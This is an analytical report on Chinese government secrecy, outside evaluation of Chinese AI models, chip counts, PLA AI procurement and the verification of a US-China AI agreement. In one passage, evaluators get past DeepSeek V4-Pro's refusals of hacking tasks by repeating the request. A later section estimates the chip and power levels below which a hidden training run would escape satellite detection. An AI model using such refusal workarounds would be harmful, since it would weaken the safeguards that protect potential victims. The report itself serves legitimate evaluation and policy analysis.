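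The State Council adopted the idea in the spring of 2022, when it told agencies in its annual list of priorities for open government to prevent leaks caused by data aggregation and leaks of "sensitive information" that was not a state secret. Before publishing anything, agencies were to consider its purpose, effect and later impact, and whether to release some information only to selected people. In 2024 the Cyberspace Administration, the Ministry of Public Security and two other central bodies wrote these concerns into regulations on the security of online government services.

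Unlike rivalry alone, this doctrine explains why officials restricted access to company registries and academic databases, most of whose contents are harmless until someone combines them. The secrecy administration posted its article four years before *Silicon Twist* and the UN assessment, so neither can have created the fear of aggregation.

The two explanations overlap, however, because the secrecy officials were worried about foreigners aggregating data. According to Radio Free Asia (2024), Kai von Carnap, who worked on the MERICS study, thinks that political events reminded the Party's leaders that others could use certain data against them. The exposures of 2022 may have made this theoretical worry urgent.

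The doctrine fits the timing of geo-blocking quite well, though this is only a correlation. Anhui began its continuous block in October 2022, about half a year after the State Council's instruction, and the Supreme People's Court first blocked foreign visitors that November. The doctrine fits the policy documents less well, since disclosure of the State Council's top series peaked in 2018 at the latest, years before the instruction. It also does not explain why most provinces, which received the same instruction as Anhui, have blocked little or nothing.

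Other governments also geo-block their websites. According to Brussee, University of Michigan researchers reported in 2020 that a range of American government and military websites refused visitors from mainland China and Hong Kong. Some used DNS blocks like those of Tibet's regional government. Russia began blocking foreign access to many government sites after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when floods of junk traffic were knocking them offline. A geo-block can therefore be an ordinary defence, and does not prove that a government has something unusual to hide.

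The share of attacks on Chinese sites that comes from abroad is uncertain. Chinese authorities said in 2019 that more than half of the attacks that overload websites with traffic came from domestic cloud platforms. Brussee concludes that slightly under half came from abroad, but this is an upper limit, because some of the attacks that didn't come from cloud platforms may have come from other machines inside China.

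The American blocks that Brussee describes target mainland China and Hong Kong. Most Chinese blocks cover the rest of the world, sometimes with an exception for Hong Kong and Taiwan. That looks more like a general fear of foreign collection or attack than a response to Washington, though China may block everyone because a block on American visitors alone would be easy to get around. Brussee tested only Chinese sites, so his figures can't be used to compare the share of sites China blocks with the share blocked by the United States or Russia.

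### Bad news and central control

Much of the data that disappeared was embarrassing at home. *How Bad Is China's Economy?* (Feng and Douglas, 2025) reports that by May 2025 officials had stopped publishing hundreds of data points that researchers and investors once used, including land sales, foreign investment, a business confidence index and the number of cremations. Weak land sales point to trouble in the property market, and cremation figures would have helped people estimate deaths from Covid.

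Foreign investors also read these series, so it's hard to tell which audience officials had in mind. The government has also stopped publishing soy sauce production figures, which seem unlikely to embarrass anyone, so some series probably ended for mundane reasons.

The case of Qin Gang is easier to interpret. MERICS notes that the foreign ministry erased him from its website after the leadership removed him as foreign minister in July 2023. Foreign governments had been meeting him for months, so the deletion kept no secret from them. The site's managers were making the public record match a decision inside the Party.

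The courts provide the best evidence for a domestic motive. The deletions of early 2021 came before *Silicon Twist* and the UN assessment. MERICS reports that judges worried criminals might use corruption verdicts as blueprints, and that many judgments that showed Chinese society in a poor light, especially in death penalty cases, have disappeared. Lawsuits against officials also almost vanished from the site, though most are local disputes, over land for example, that few foreigners follow. Court staff kept access to judgments through an internal database while the public lost access to many of them, as we would expect if the motive were domestic.

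The internal database also suggests why central leaders gave up openness even though it had served them. They had promoted it largely so that citizens would report on local officials. MERICS points out that the court published judgments partly to supervise judges from above. Once the Supreme People's Court can search every judgment itself, it needs outside readers less. Other ministries may have reasoned the same way. That is a guess, but it fits the State Council's 2021 instruction that agencies speak to the outside "with a uniform voice".

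Central control also harms the leadership, because an internal database helps only the people who have access to it. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that Chinese officials, as well as foreign scholars, will find it harder to spot social problems and design sensible policies.

Domestic politics cannot fully explain the closing. Chinese users with a local phone number can still search Qichacha, so closing it to foreigners did not keep bad news from the Chinese public. Disclosure about the environment and education has also kept rising, though a government trying to hide its failures would probably have restricted it.

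Chinese officials may separate foreign and domestic threats less clearly than foreign analysts do. Brussee quotes a definition of Chinese cybersecurity as preventing any risk "to the integrity of the Party-led regime", which covers both hacked servers and damaging news stories. He also cites a state-affiliated researcher who feared that some foreign governments might use official information to "create divisions among the Chinese people". On this view, a foreign report on Xinjiang is dangerous partly because Chinese people may hear about it.

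CSET researchers suggested in Time that Beijing cares more about controlling its message than about the accuracy of American analysis. They may be right, but the explanation is hard to test because almost any deletion can count as controlling the message.

### Website inspectors and slow connections

Since 2019 the General Office of the State Council has inspected government websites every year, and it requires ministries and provinces to inspect their own every quarter. The results count towards officials' annual evaluations and so can affect their promotion. Some failures act as vetoes, so a single one fails both the website and the department responsible. According to Brussee, these include leaks of state secrets and "serious negative opinion arising from website management". A site also fails if at least 5 per cent of test requests over a week do not load within 15 seconds.

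The rules include no test of foreign access. They are also vague about security methods and require managers only to take "necessary measures" against attacks and intrusions. Officials are under considerable pressure to respond to inspections. In Wuxi, a city near Shanghai, they have one working day after receiving their results to submit a plan to fix the problems.

A manager in a provincial office has reasons to block foreign visitors from its website even without an order from Beijing. A block will stop some attacks and keep out foreign researchers who might find a forgotten spreadsheet and cause a scandal by publicizing it. Blocking doesn't count against the office in the inspection, and foreign scholars who can't open the page have no way to complain to the manager's superiors.

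Anhui's government may have reasoned this way. In its report on website inspections for the third quarter of 2022, the province's general office treated wording errors in official documents as a sign of "inadequate cybersecurity defences". The continuous block on foreign visitors began that October. The timing suggests a link, but no one has shown that the inspection led to the block.

Incentives alone do not seem to explain the blocks. If they did, blocks should have spread soon after 2019, and most sites should have one by now. Widespread blocking began only in 2022, and the great majority of government sites still do not openly refuse foreigners. The State Council's warning about aggregation seems the most likely reason that a few offices came to see foreign readers as a danger. Beijing identified the danger but left local officials to decide how to respond, which would also explain why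 methods differ so much between provinces and why Jiangxi could drop its block within months.

The inspections may also encourage deletion. An official whose document causes an outcry risks a veto, so it is sensible to take the document down quickly, even if it was lawful and accurate. The same caution could lead an office to remove a whole class of records when only a few are awkward.

Weak networks can make government sites inaccessible without anyone intending it. Time-outs account for most of the government sites that do not load abroad, and people in China evidently have trouble too. When Brussee typed "government website" into Baidu, China's main search engine, the fourth suggested completion was "cannot open government website". But neglect cannot explain why plans go unpublished or judgments are deleted.

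Brussee found no public order for geo-blocking, but he adds that Beijing would be unlikely to announce such a strategy if it had one, so the lack of a public order proves little. If the State Council added a test from Frankfurt to its website inspections and Anhui still kept its block, it would be much harder to attribute the block to local incentives.

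## What can be seen of Chinese AI, chips and military projects

Chinese AI is easier to study from abroad than most subjects Beijing has closed off, because anyone can download and test many of the best Chinese models. The chips that trained the models are much harder to count, and outsiders know least about what the army does with the systems it buys. American companies and the Pentagon keep some of the same secrets, so China's secrecy has to be judged against theirs.

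### Models anyone can download

A language model consists mostly of its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private and let customers use the models over the internet. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai publish the weights of many of their models, so a laboratory in London can run those models on its own machines without asking anyone in China.

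The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published such a test in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* compares the hacking skills of two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with those of closed American models. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best American models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

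AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which came out just under seven months earlier.

AISI concludes that the Chinese models trail by four to seven months, compared with six to ten for the open models of 2025. That estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new. DeepSeek's lag on that test must be more than seven months, though AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short tasks.

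The lag of a few months is also measured against older American models, and it could grow. In April 2026 two newer American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has recorded, and AISI does not predict when open models will match them. AISI and its American counterpart later jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models.

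These results cover only hacking, and AISI probably underestimates the Chinese models slightly because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them. But the tests revealed details that a company might not have disclosed. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a hacking task, and the testers overcame this by repeating the request a few times. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with V4-Pro.

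### What the weights leave out

The weights reveal a model's size and design, and Chinese companies often publish technical papers that say more. With both, outsiders can check some claims about training. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model, from December 2024, is a good example. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter (one of the weights) in use and each token (a fragment of text). V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time, and DeepSeek said it had trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens:

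6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek also reported using 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. Dividing the number of operations by that time gives about 330 trillion operations per second for each chip, roughly a third of its rated speed at the usual 16-bit precision. That rate is believable, so the company's figures are consistent with each other, but this doesn't prove them, because nobody can work out the number of training tokens from the model's weights.

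The figures also cover only the final training of V3. DeepSeek's report says its cost estimate of about $5.6 million excludes earlier research and experiments, a caveat that much of the press coverage omitted. To learn how much compute DeepSeek used in 2024, an outsider would need the company's records of everything it ran.

The weights don't come with a list of the training data either, though testers can sometimes get a model to repeat passages it has memorised. They also don't show what a company has withheld. Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models but withheld those of Qwen3-Max, its largest in 2025. If a developer found that an early version helped people make weapons and then trained it to refuse, the finished weights would contain no record of the finding.

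American companies also keep most of this private. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the size of their leading models, the compute that went into them, or their weights. But they publish long reports on their own safety tests with each major model, and Chinese developers rarely publish as much about theirs. DeepSeek gave more detail on safety when it submitted its R1 model to peer review at the journal *Nature* in 2025.

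### Chinese and American firms on the same scale

Two indexes grade Chinese and American developers by the same rules. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives 13 companies a score out of 100 for what they disclose about building and distributing their models. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has a panel of experts grade safety practices at nine companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The previous edition (2025) covered eight.

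| Developer | Transparency, December 2025 | Safety, December 2025 | Safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | C+ | C+ |
| Google | 41 | C | C |
| OpenAI | 35 | C+ | C |
| DeepSeek | 32 | D | F |
| Meta | 31 | D | Fourth place |
| Alibaba | 26 | D− | Fifth or sixth place |
| xAI | 14 | D | F |
| Z.ai | Not scored | D | Fifth or sixth place |

Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) ranks DeepSeek between OpenAI and Meta on transparency, and Alibaba well ahead of Elon Musk's xAI. IBM received the top score, 95, so a company can disclose a great deal if it wants to. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not submit reports on themselves, so the Stanford team compiled them from public material. Anthropic and xAI did not submit reports either.

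AI companies' average transparency score fell from 58 to 40 in a year, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Part of the fall comes from stricter scoring rules and the addition of four low-scoring companies. Companies across the industry disclose least about training data, training compute and what happens after release. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that ten companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI, disclose nothing about their energy use, so outsiders cannot use company figures to estimate their compute from electricity consumption.

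The safety grades are less useful for judging secrecy, because an outside panel can reward only what it can see. If Z.ai tests its models carefully but doesn't say so, it may get the same grade as a company that doesn't test. Grades also differ less between countries than between companies. xAI, DeepSeek and France's Mistral all failed in July 2026, while Alibaba and Z.ai passed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the panel also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause development at specified danger thresholds.

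### What the regulator knows

Chinese AI companies have to tell their government much more than they tell the public. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could sway public opinion have had to file them with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Similar rules have applied to generative AI services since August 2023. The regulator publishes part of this information in two registers.

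For each algorithm, the public register gives the company, the product, the type of algorithm and a short description of how it works. Matt Sheehan and Sharon Du of the Carnegie Endowment, who studied the register in 2022, found from the filing instructions that the regulator asks companies for much more, including information on training data and an assessment of security risks. The regulator does not publish those parts.

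The list of generative AI services gives even less detail, with little beyond each service's name, company, province and filing date. At the end of 2024 it had 302 entries. It shows who is offering AI to the Chinese public, and it may be the only public sign that a small company in an inland province has a model. The rules exempt models that a developer doesn't offer to the public in China, so the list would not include an army system or an unreleased DeepSeek model.

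The United States has no national register of this kind. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, which is more useful to outsiders than a name and a date in a register. But Chinese regulators may well know more about ordinary Chinese chatbots than the US government knows about American ones.

### Researchers told to stay home

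Conversations with researchers used to fill some of these gaps, but Chinese AI experts have become harder to meet abroad. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared the travelers might give away secrets, or the US government might detain an executive and use him as leverage in negotiations. Those who went anyway were to report their plans beforehand and brief the authorities afterwards. Weeks later, The Information, an American technology publication, reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports.

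Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and no published rule shows how many people the limits cover. Chinese researchers still publish in English and attend some conferences, so the limits probably matter most for informal questions that papers don't answer, such as which experiments failed or whether a company's safety team can delay a release. American laboratories also require their staff to keep their work confidential, but the US government does not generally stop civilian AI researchers from travelling. It does refuse visas to some Chinese scientists, which prevents the same conversations.

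### Counting chips

Nobody outside China has a reliable count of its AI chips. Analysts estimate legal imports, smuggled chips and domestic output separately, then add them up, and each estimate has its own weaknesses.

Legal chip imports are the easiest to estimate, because Nvidia publishes its revenue by region. It reported $17.1 billion from China in the financial year that ended in January 2025. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to comply with American export rules. If all of that revenue had come from H20s at an assumed $13,000 each, Nvidia would have sold about 1.3 million of them. The real number was lower, because the revenue includes gaming cards and other products. Chinese companies also rent or own chips in other countries, which this method can miss.

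The scale of chip smuggling is far less certain. The Wire China cites an estimate by the think tank CNAS that smugglers brought around 140,000 American chips into China in 2024. That is the middle of a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, so the single figure suggests too much precision. CNAS also estimated a range for the share of China's AI training compute that came from smuggled chips, with 40 per cent at the top.

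Analysts estimate domestic chip output from the number of silicon wafers a plant processes, the number of processors that fit on each wafer and the share of processors that work. As a made-up example, suppose a plant sets aside 4,000 wafers a month for AI chips, each wafer holds 80 processors, and 40 per cent of them work. The plant makes 128,000 working processors a month. If each finished chip needs two, that is 64,000 chips a month, or 768,000 a year. If only 20 per cent work, the yearly total falls to 384,000. The estimate depends directly on the share that works, which is a closely guarded secret in the industry. A shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need could lower output further.

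Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and estimates of its 2025 output differed about fourfold. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 that year. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, later estimated about 800,000. The two estimates may cover different things, since Huawei could also assemble chips from processors it had earlier obtained from Taiwan. An official defending export controls also has some reason to prefer a low number.

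The Chinese government publishes totals for computing capacity. In mid-2025 the industry ministry put the country's capacity for AI at 788 exaflops, or 788 billion billion operations per second. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, reaches just under a thousandth of an exaflop at 16-bit precision. If the ministry used that precision, its total equals roughly 800,000 H100s. Without a list of the machines, nobody abroad can check the total.

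Data centre capacity is also a poor guide to how much computing power is used. Developers and local governments announced hundreds of data centre projects in 2023 and 2024, and MIT Technology Review relayed reports in the Chinese press that as much as 80 per cent of the newly built capacity was idle. Adding up announcements would therefore greatly overstate the computing power companies had available for training.

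The hardware used to train published models is easier to identify, because developers often name it. The Wire China cites a finding by Epoch AI, a research group, that over 90 per cent of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western hardware. The figure counts models rather than the compute used to train them, and most of the period came before Huawei's chips were widely available. It also doesn't cover models whose developers didn't disclose their hardware.

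### The supercomputers that left the list

For years outsiders could learn about China's fastest computers from the Top500, a list that ranks supercomputers twice a year on a standard test. Owners choose whether to enter. A Chinese machine held first place from June 2013 until June 2018, and in November 2019 China had more than 220 of the 500 systems, more than any other country. By November 2024 it had 63, because it had largely stopped entering new machines and faster ones from other countries had pushed its old ones off the list.

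Chinese scientists kept building supercomputers. In 2021 a Chinese team won the Gordon Bell Prize, the main award for scientific computing, for work on a new Sunway machine. The machine had about 42 million processor cores and had never been on the list. The team had to describe it to compete for the prize, so outsiders learned of it from a scientific paper. The most likely reason China left the list is fear of American sanctions. The United States had restricted exports to several Chinese supercomputing centres since 2015, and a high ranking drew attention to a machine's chips.

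The list was never a good guide to AI computing, and most of the largest private AI clusters in the United States aren't on it either. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and Heim tried to fill the gap with data from public sources on about 500 AI machines worldwide. The United States had about 75 per cent of the computing performance in their data, and China had 15 per cent.

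Pilz and colleagues estimated that their data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total computing performance. The data show a five-to-one American lead, which is accurate only if they captured the same share of each country's performance. If they captured 20 per cent of American performance and 10 per cent of Chinese, the real lead would be two and a half to one. They withheld the names of the Chinese systems and rounded their figures in the data they released, which gives their sources some protection but prevents readers from looking up entries they doubt.

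### What the army asks for

The PLA buys some of its AI through public notices, which are the best open evidence of what it wants. A request for proposals describes a system that a unit wants, and an award notice names the winning bidder. Neither proves that the supplier delivered the system or that the PLA uses it.

The 9,000 AI-related requests that Probasco and colleagues collected from 2023 and 2024 are surprisingly specific. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft or other airborne devices at once, over distances of more than 200 miles. Another was for software that would score people by the dangerous websites they had registered on. Many concerned detecting ships and submarines, where the American navy has an advantage.

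None of the requests was for a major weapon. Many had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, so they were probably trials. Probasco and colleagues do not count the requests by military task, because many are vague or cover several tasks. They also have no information on how well the finished systems performed.

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) analyses 2,857 award notices from the same two years, covering contracts that went to 1,560 organisations. The 2,090 notices that gave a price totalled $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each. Nearly three-quarters of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts were companies that did not describe themselves as state-owned. But established state companies and military-linked universities dominated the list of biggest winners.

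Their study says awards rose 16 per cent between the last eight months of 2023 and the same months of 2024, but its counts, 1,039 and 1,249, give a rise of 20 per cent. The first four months of 2023 can't be compared because some of the notices are missing.

Nobody can say what share of the PLA's purchases involves AI. Datenna, a company that sells data on Chinese organisations, has collected more than 850,000 PLA procurement records since 2020 and marked only 1,617 as related to AI. McFaul and colleagues found more than that in just two years of awards, partly because they counted things like virtual reality and smart manufacturing. The total number of procurement records is also unclear. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* says that the PLA's procurement platform posts around 25,000 notices a day. At that rate, Datenna's collection equals about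 34 days of notices. Either Datenna has a small part of the record or the two figures measure very different things.

Jamestown, a research organisation in Washington, found dozens of notices over six months of 2025 that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Taipei Times (2025) reports that Reuters saw the report before publication and found supporting evidence in tenders and patents, but could not verify every tender. Jamestown also read Chinese military journals and found mixed enthusiasm for the models. Researchers at an army academy wrote that R1 was too big for small drones in the field, while the more compact V3 sometimes gave unstable advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively.

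McFaul and Bresnick describe a PLA laboratory that asked in May 2025 for sixteen Nvidia H100s to run models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. American rules bar the export of these chips to China. The request doesn't show that either company works for the PLA, because the models' weights are public and a military unit can download them as easily as AISI can. The Future of Life Institute notes that Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai deny American allegations of military ties, and those denials could be true even if the PLA runs their models.

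The strongest claim about chips comes from WireScreen, a data company that studied more than 3,800 tenders from 2019 to 2025. The headline of its press release, *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), goes further than the evidence. The tenders name particular chips about 540 times, and nearly half of those mentions are of Nvidia's A100 and A800, but The Wire China points out that the records do not show whether controlled chips reached the PLA. Nvidia dismissed the idea that the PLA relies on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs". McFaul and Bresnick, who favour tighter controls, accept that public tenders cannot show how many American chips the PLA uses.

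### How that source has shrunk

The PLA is still publishing notices. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026, and awards were rising in the years with the best data. But the public record of past notices has shrunk, since the 9,000 requests are no longer online.

Some notices disappear quickly. In November 2025 the PLA suspended four universities from procurement in one of its military regions after a bid-rigging investigation. Asia Society's *PLA Watch* (2025) reports that the notices about it appeared only briefly on the official platform. Someone checking the site monthly could easily have missed them.

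A researcher starting today therefore cannot repeat CSET's procurement study from the original website. A few think tanks and data companies still have copies of the evidence, and some sell it. In War on the Rocks, an analyst who plays the Chinese side in war games also complains that the military textbooks that used to explain how the PLA expects to fight are dwindling or out of date.

The Pentagon discloses more about money and oversight than China does. It publishes detailed budget requests, while China publishes little more than a defence total. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, reported that the Pentagon had counted at least 685 AI projects. No independent auditor in China publishes such a figure for the PLA. American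 companies are also open about wanting military work. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models and now seek defence partnerships, according to the Future of Life Institute.

The Pentagon's count left out classified projects, however, and federal rules exempt the Pentagon from publishing the list of AI uses required of civilian agencies. A Chinese analyst who reads American contracts and budgets can learn who is being paid, and often for what. But finding out which model the US military recently used to help choose a target would be about as hard for that analyst as learning the same about China's military would be for an analyst in Washington.

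## What an AI agreement would have to verify, and why checking exposes secrets

The United States and China could agree to limit AI if each knew just enough about the other's programmes to tell whether it was keeping its promise. How much they would need to know depends on what they promise.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) sets out a deliberately demanding case in which each of the two countries would have to declare in advance any AI training run above a set amount of compute, or processing power, and let the other monitor it. Neither could carry out a run that large in secret. The agreement would not cap what anyone builds, but each government would have warning of what the other was about to build.

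Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, thinks such a deal is plausible only if neither side expects a short lead to become permanent. No monitoring system can give a government a reason to warn its rival if that government believes it is about to win for good.

### What each side would need to know

To check this agreement, Washington would need to know how many suitable chips China has, where they are, what they are computing, and whether China has any undeclared sites. Beijing would need to know the same about the United States. An inspector at a declared data centre has to check both that the declared work was what the operator claimed and that nothing else ran alongside it, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND.

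Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (FLOP), about 30 times what DeepSeek reported for the final training of its V3 model. Suppose also that each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of the rated speed of Nvidia's H100 at 16-bit precision. DeepSeek's own figures imply about a third of the rated speed.

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

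A run of 90 days would therefore need about 32,000 chips.

Suppose that China has about one million such chips and that Washington knows the total only to within 20 per cent. The million is an invented round number, but a 20 per cent error is not especially pessimistic, since estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differed fourfold. China could then have 200,000 more chips than Washington thinks, enough for six such runs at once. Together they could finish one run in about two weeks, if combining them lost no efficiency. With such a poor baseline, inspectors could account for every declared chip and still miss that run.

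Washington would have to find the extra chips by looking for the buildings that house them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judge that satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, roughly the demand of 10,000 H100s. A data centre of that size is recognisable by its cooling equipment. It fits into about 2,000 square metres but may need cooling towers normally found on much bigger buildings. A data centre with only 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre shipping container.

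Whether anyone can find a cheater therefore depends largely on the threshold. The table assumes the same chip speed and one kilowatt of power per chip.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Chips for a 90-day run | Power | Would satellites find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 320 MW | Yes, unless the owner hides it well |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 32 MW | Yes, unless the owner hides it |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 3 MW | Unlikely |
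| 10²⁴ | 320 | 0.3 MW | No |

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements or for ways to verify them. Four would ban training above a fixed amount of compute, and their limits cover this whole range. The limit would also have to fall over time, because better algorithms achieve the same ability with less compute.

A cheater willing to wait longer needs fewer chips than the table shows. A site with ten thousand chips, about the smallest that satellites reliably find, would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 290 days. The cheater might also split the work among several smaller sites.

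Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden sites are the weakest point of any such agreement, and the arithmetic supports this. But their 10-megawatt limit rests on a single public study, in which a computer program found every data centre above that size and missed the four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. Sales records also help, since Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing to leave about a million unaccounted for. That is enough for about 30 runs at the 10²⁶ threshold, though those chips are probably spread among many owners and countries.

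### Why an innocent state might refuse inspectors

Inspectors could check what satellites cannot, but states often refuse to let them in, even some states that are not cheating. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute this to a "transparency-security trade-off", in which access good enough to prove that a state is complying may also reveal secrets that its rival could use against it.

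They set this out in a model of two states, one that might arm in secret and one that watches it. Leaving out a small discount for the future, the first state will keep its promise if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the watching state detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race, so it is also the most the watching state can offer as a reward. G is what the cheater gains by succeeding rather than being punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

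With invented values of 10 for S, 1 for k, 0.2 for λ and 30 for G, the watching state needs at least a 37.5 per cent chance of detecting the effort. If G rises to 45, it needs at least 75 per cent. The more decisive governments think a lead in AI would be, the better the monitoring has to be.

That sets a minimum for monitoring, but the inspected state will accept only so much. Suppose the access needed for a 75 per cent chance of detection also shows American planners which data centres serve the Chinese army and how to disable them. Washington might then gain more from using that knowledge than from keeping the deal, and Beijing would foresee this and refuse the access. No deal is possible when it requires more monitoring than the inspected state will accept. In the model, the two sides could always reach a deal if inspection revealed nothing except compliance, however tempting it was to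 cheat.

Coe and Vaynman support the model with evidence from three periods. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could monitor, but not armies or air forces, which would have required inspectors. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own. Three periods cannot prove a general law, but Iraq is a striking case because its secrecy led to an invasion.

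The trade-off between inspection and secrecy is harsher for closed states. An inspector learns little that isn't already public in a country where the press reports freely and private firms own the sites, but almost everything an inspector sees is new if the government hides the state of its economy, its army and its internal quarrels. The loss of access to Chinese records therefore makes an agreement harder, because the United States needs more inspection when it can learn less by other means, and each inspection exposes more when less is already public. The United States has secrets to protect too, and more of them are worth stealing if its laboratories are ahead.

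The technology also matters. Daley uses two variables from Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe. One is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. The other is integration, or how deeply the technology is built into ordinary industry and military work. When uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look more closely, and when the technology is deeply integrated, they see more that is unrelated to the inspection. A missile silo is easy to recognise and has little to do with the rest of the economy. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets.

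Nuclear fuel falls between the two. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside. But the plant is separate from most other industry, so they learn little about anything else.

A large data centre is easy to recognise from outside, but the chips inside look the same whether they are training a chatbot or a system for picking targets. One cluster may serve companies, intelligence analysts and the army in the same week. Daley's agreement avoids part of this problem because it covers every large training run, whatever its purpose. Inspectors would only have to tell large runs from everything else, though they would still be working in buildings that hold many other people's secrets.

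### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley accepts that better tools can let states learn more while intruding less, but argues that they may also make agreement harder. Good enough software could combine a seemingly harmless list of when a laboratory's chips were busy with satellite images, electricity use and job advertisements to work out how often the laboratory runs experiments and when its next model is due. The laboratory's government also has to worry about what future software will find in the same stored data.

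Beijing already thinks this way, as its long-standing fear of data aggregation shows.

Daley then describes a feedback loop. A state that fears such inferences hands over less data, which makes its rival less sure that the state is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival's capital cite this doubt to demand more access. The first state sees the demand as confirming its fear of spying and restricts its data further.

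He illustrates the politics with the nuclear test ban talks of 1963. Moscow offered three inspections a year on its territory, and Washington wanted seven. No instrument could show which number was right, because each reflected how much doubt a government would accept. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors. Opponents of a full ban also pointed to a real technique, setting off a bomb in a large cavity to muffle the shock, and treated any chance that it might work as proof that nobody could verify a ban. Opponents of a compute threshold could use the same tactic, since they can always imagine a hidden run just too small to detect.

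This argument rests on history and logic, and nobody has measured the loop for AI. It applies much better to data that a state has to hand over than to what satellites can photograph. China cannot hide the roof of a large data centre by refusing to sign a treaty, so better analysis of satellite photographs makes verification easier without giving Beijing a new reason to refuse. For data that must be handed over, Daley proposes "filterability", which means designing each channel so that it provides the answer to one question about compliance and the inspected side can check what information left the building. He admits that whether this would work against a determined state is conjecture.

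### Declarations and chip registers

The simplest method is for each government to declare its large data centres and planned training runs. A declaration proves little alone, but it gives inspectors a statement to test, and a false entry is itself a violation. Governments could start at once. However, a rival could use the list of sites to choose targets, and advance notice of training runs to predict when to expect new models.

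*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to stop the development of superhuman AI. According to its commentary, intelligence agencies probably know where the large AI data centres are, so declaring them would reveal little. Declaring small ones would reveal much more, and the draft would monitor clusters of as few as 16 H100 chips, which are far too small for any satellite to find.

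Beijing would also need its own truthful count. Chinese AI companies' existing filings leave out military systems and unreleased models. Local officials, who have often hidden bad news from the capital, would have to report half-empty data centres.

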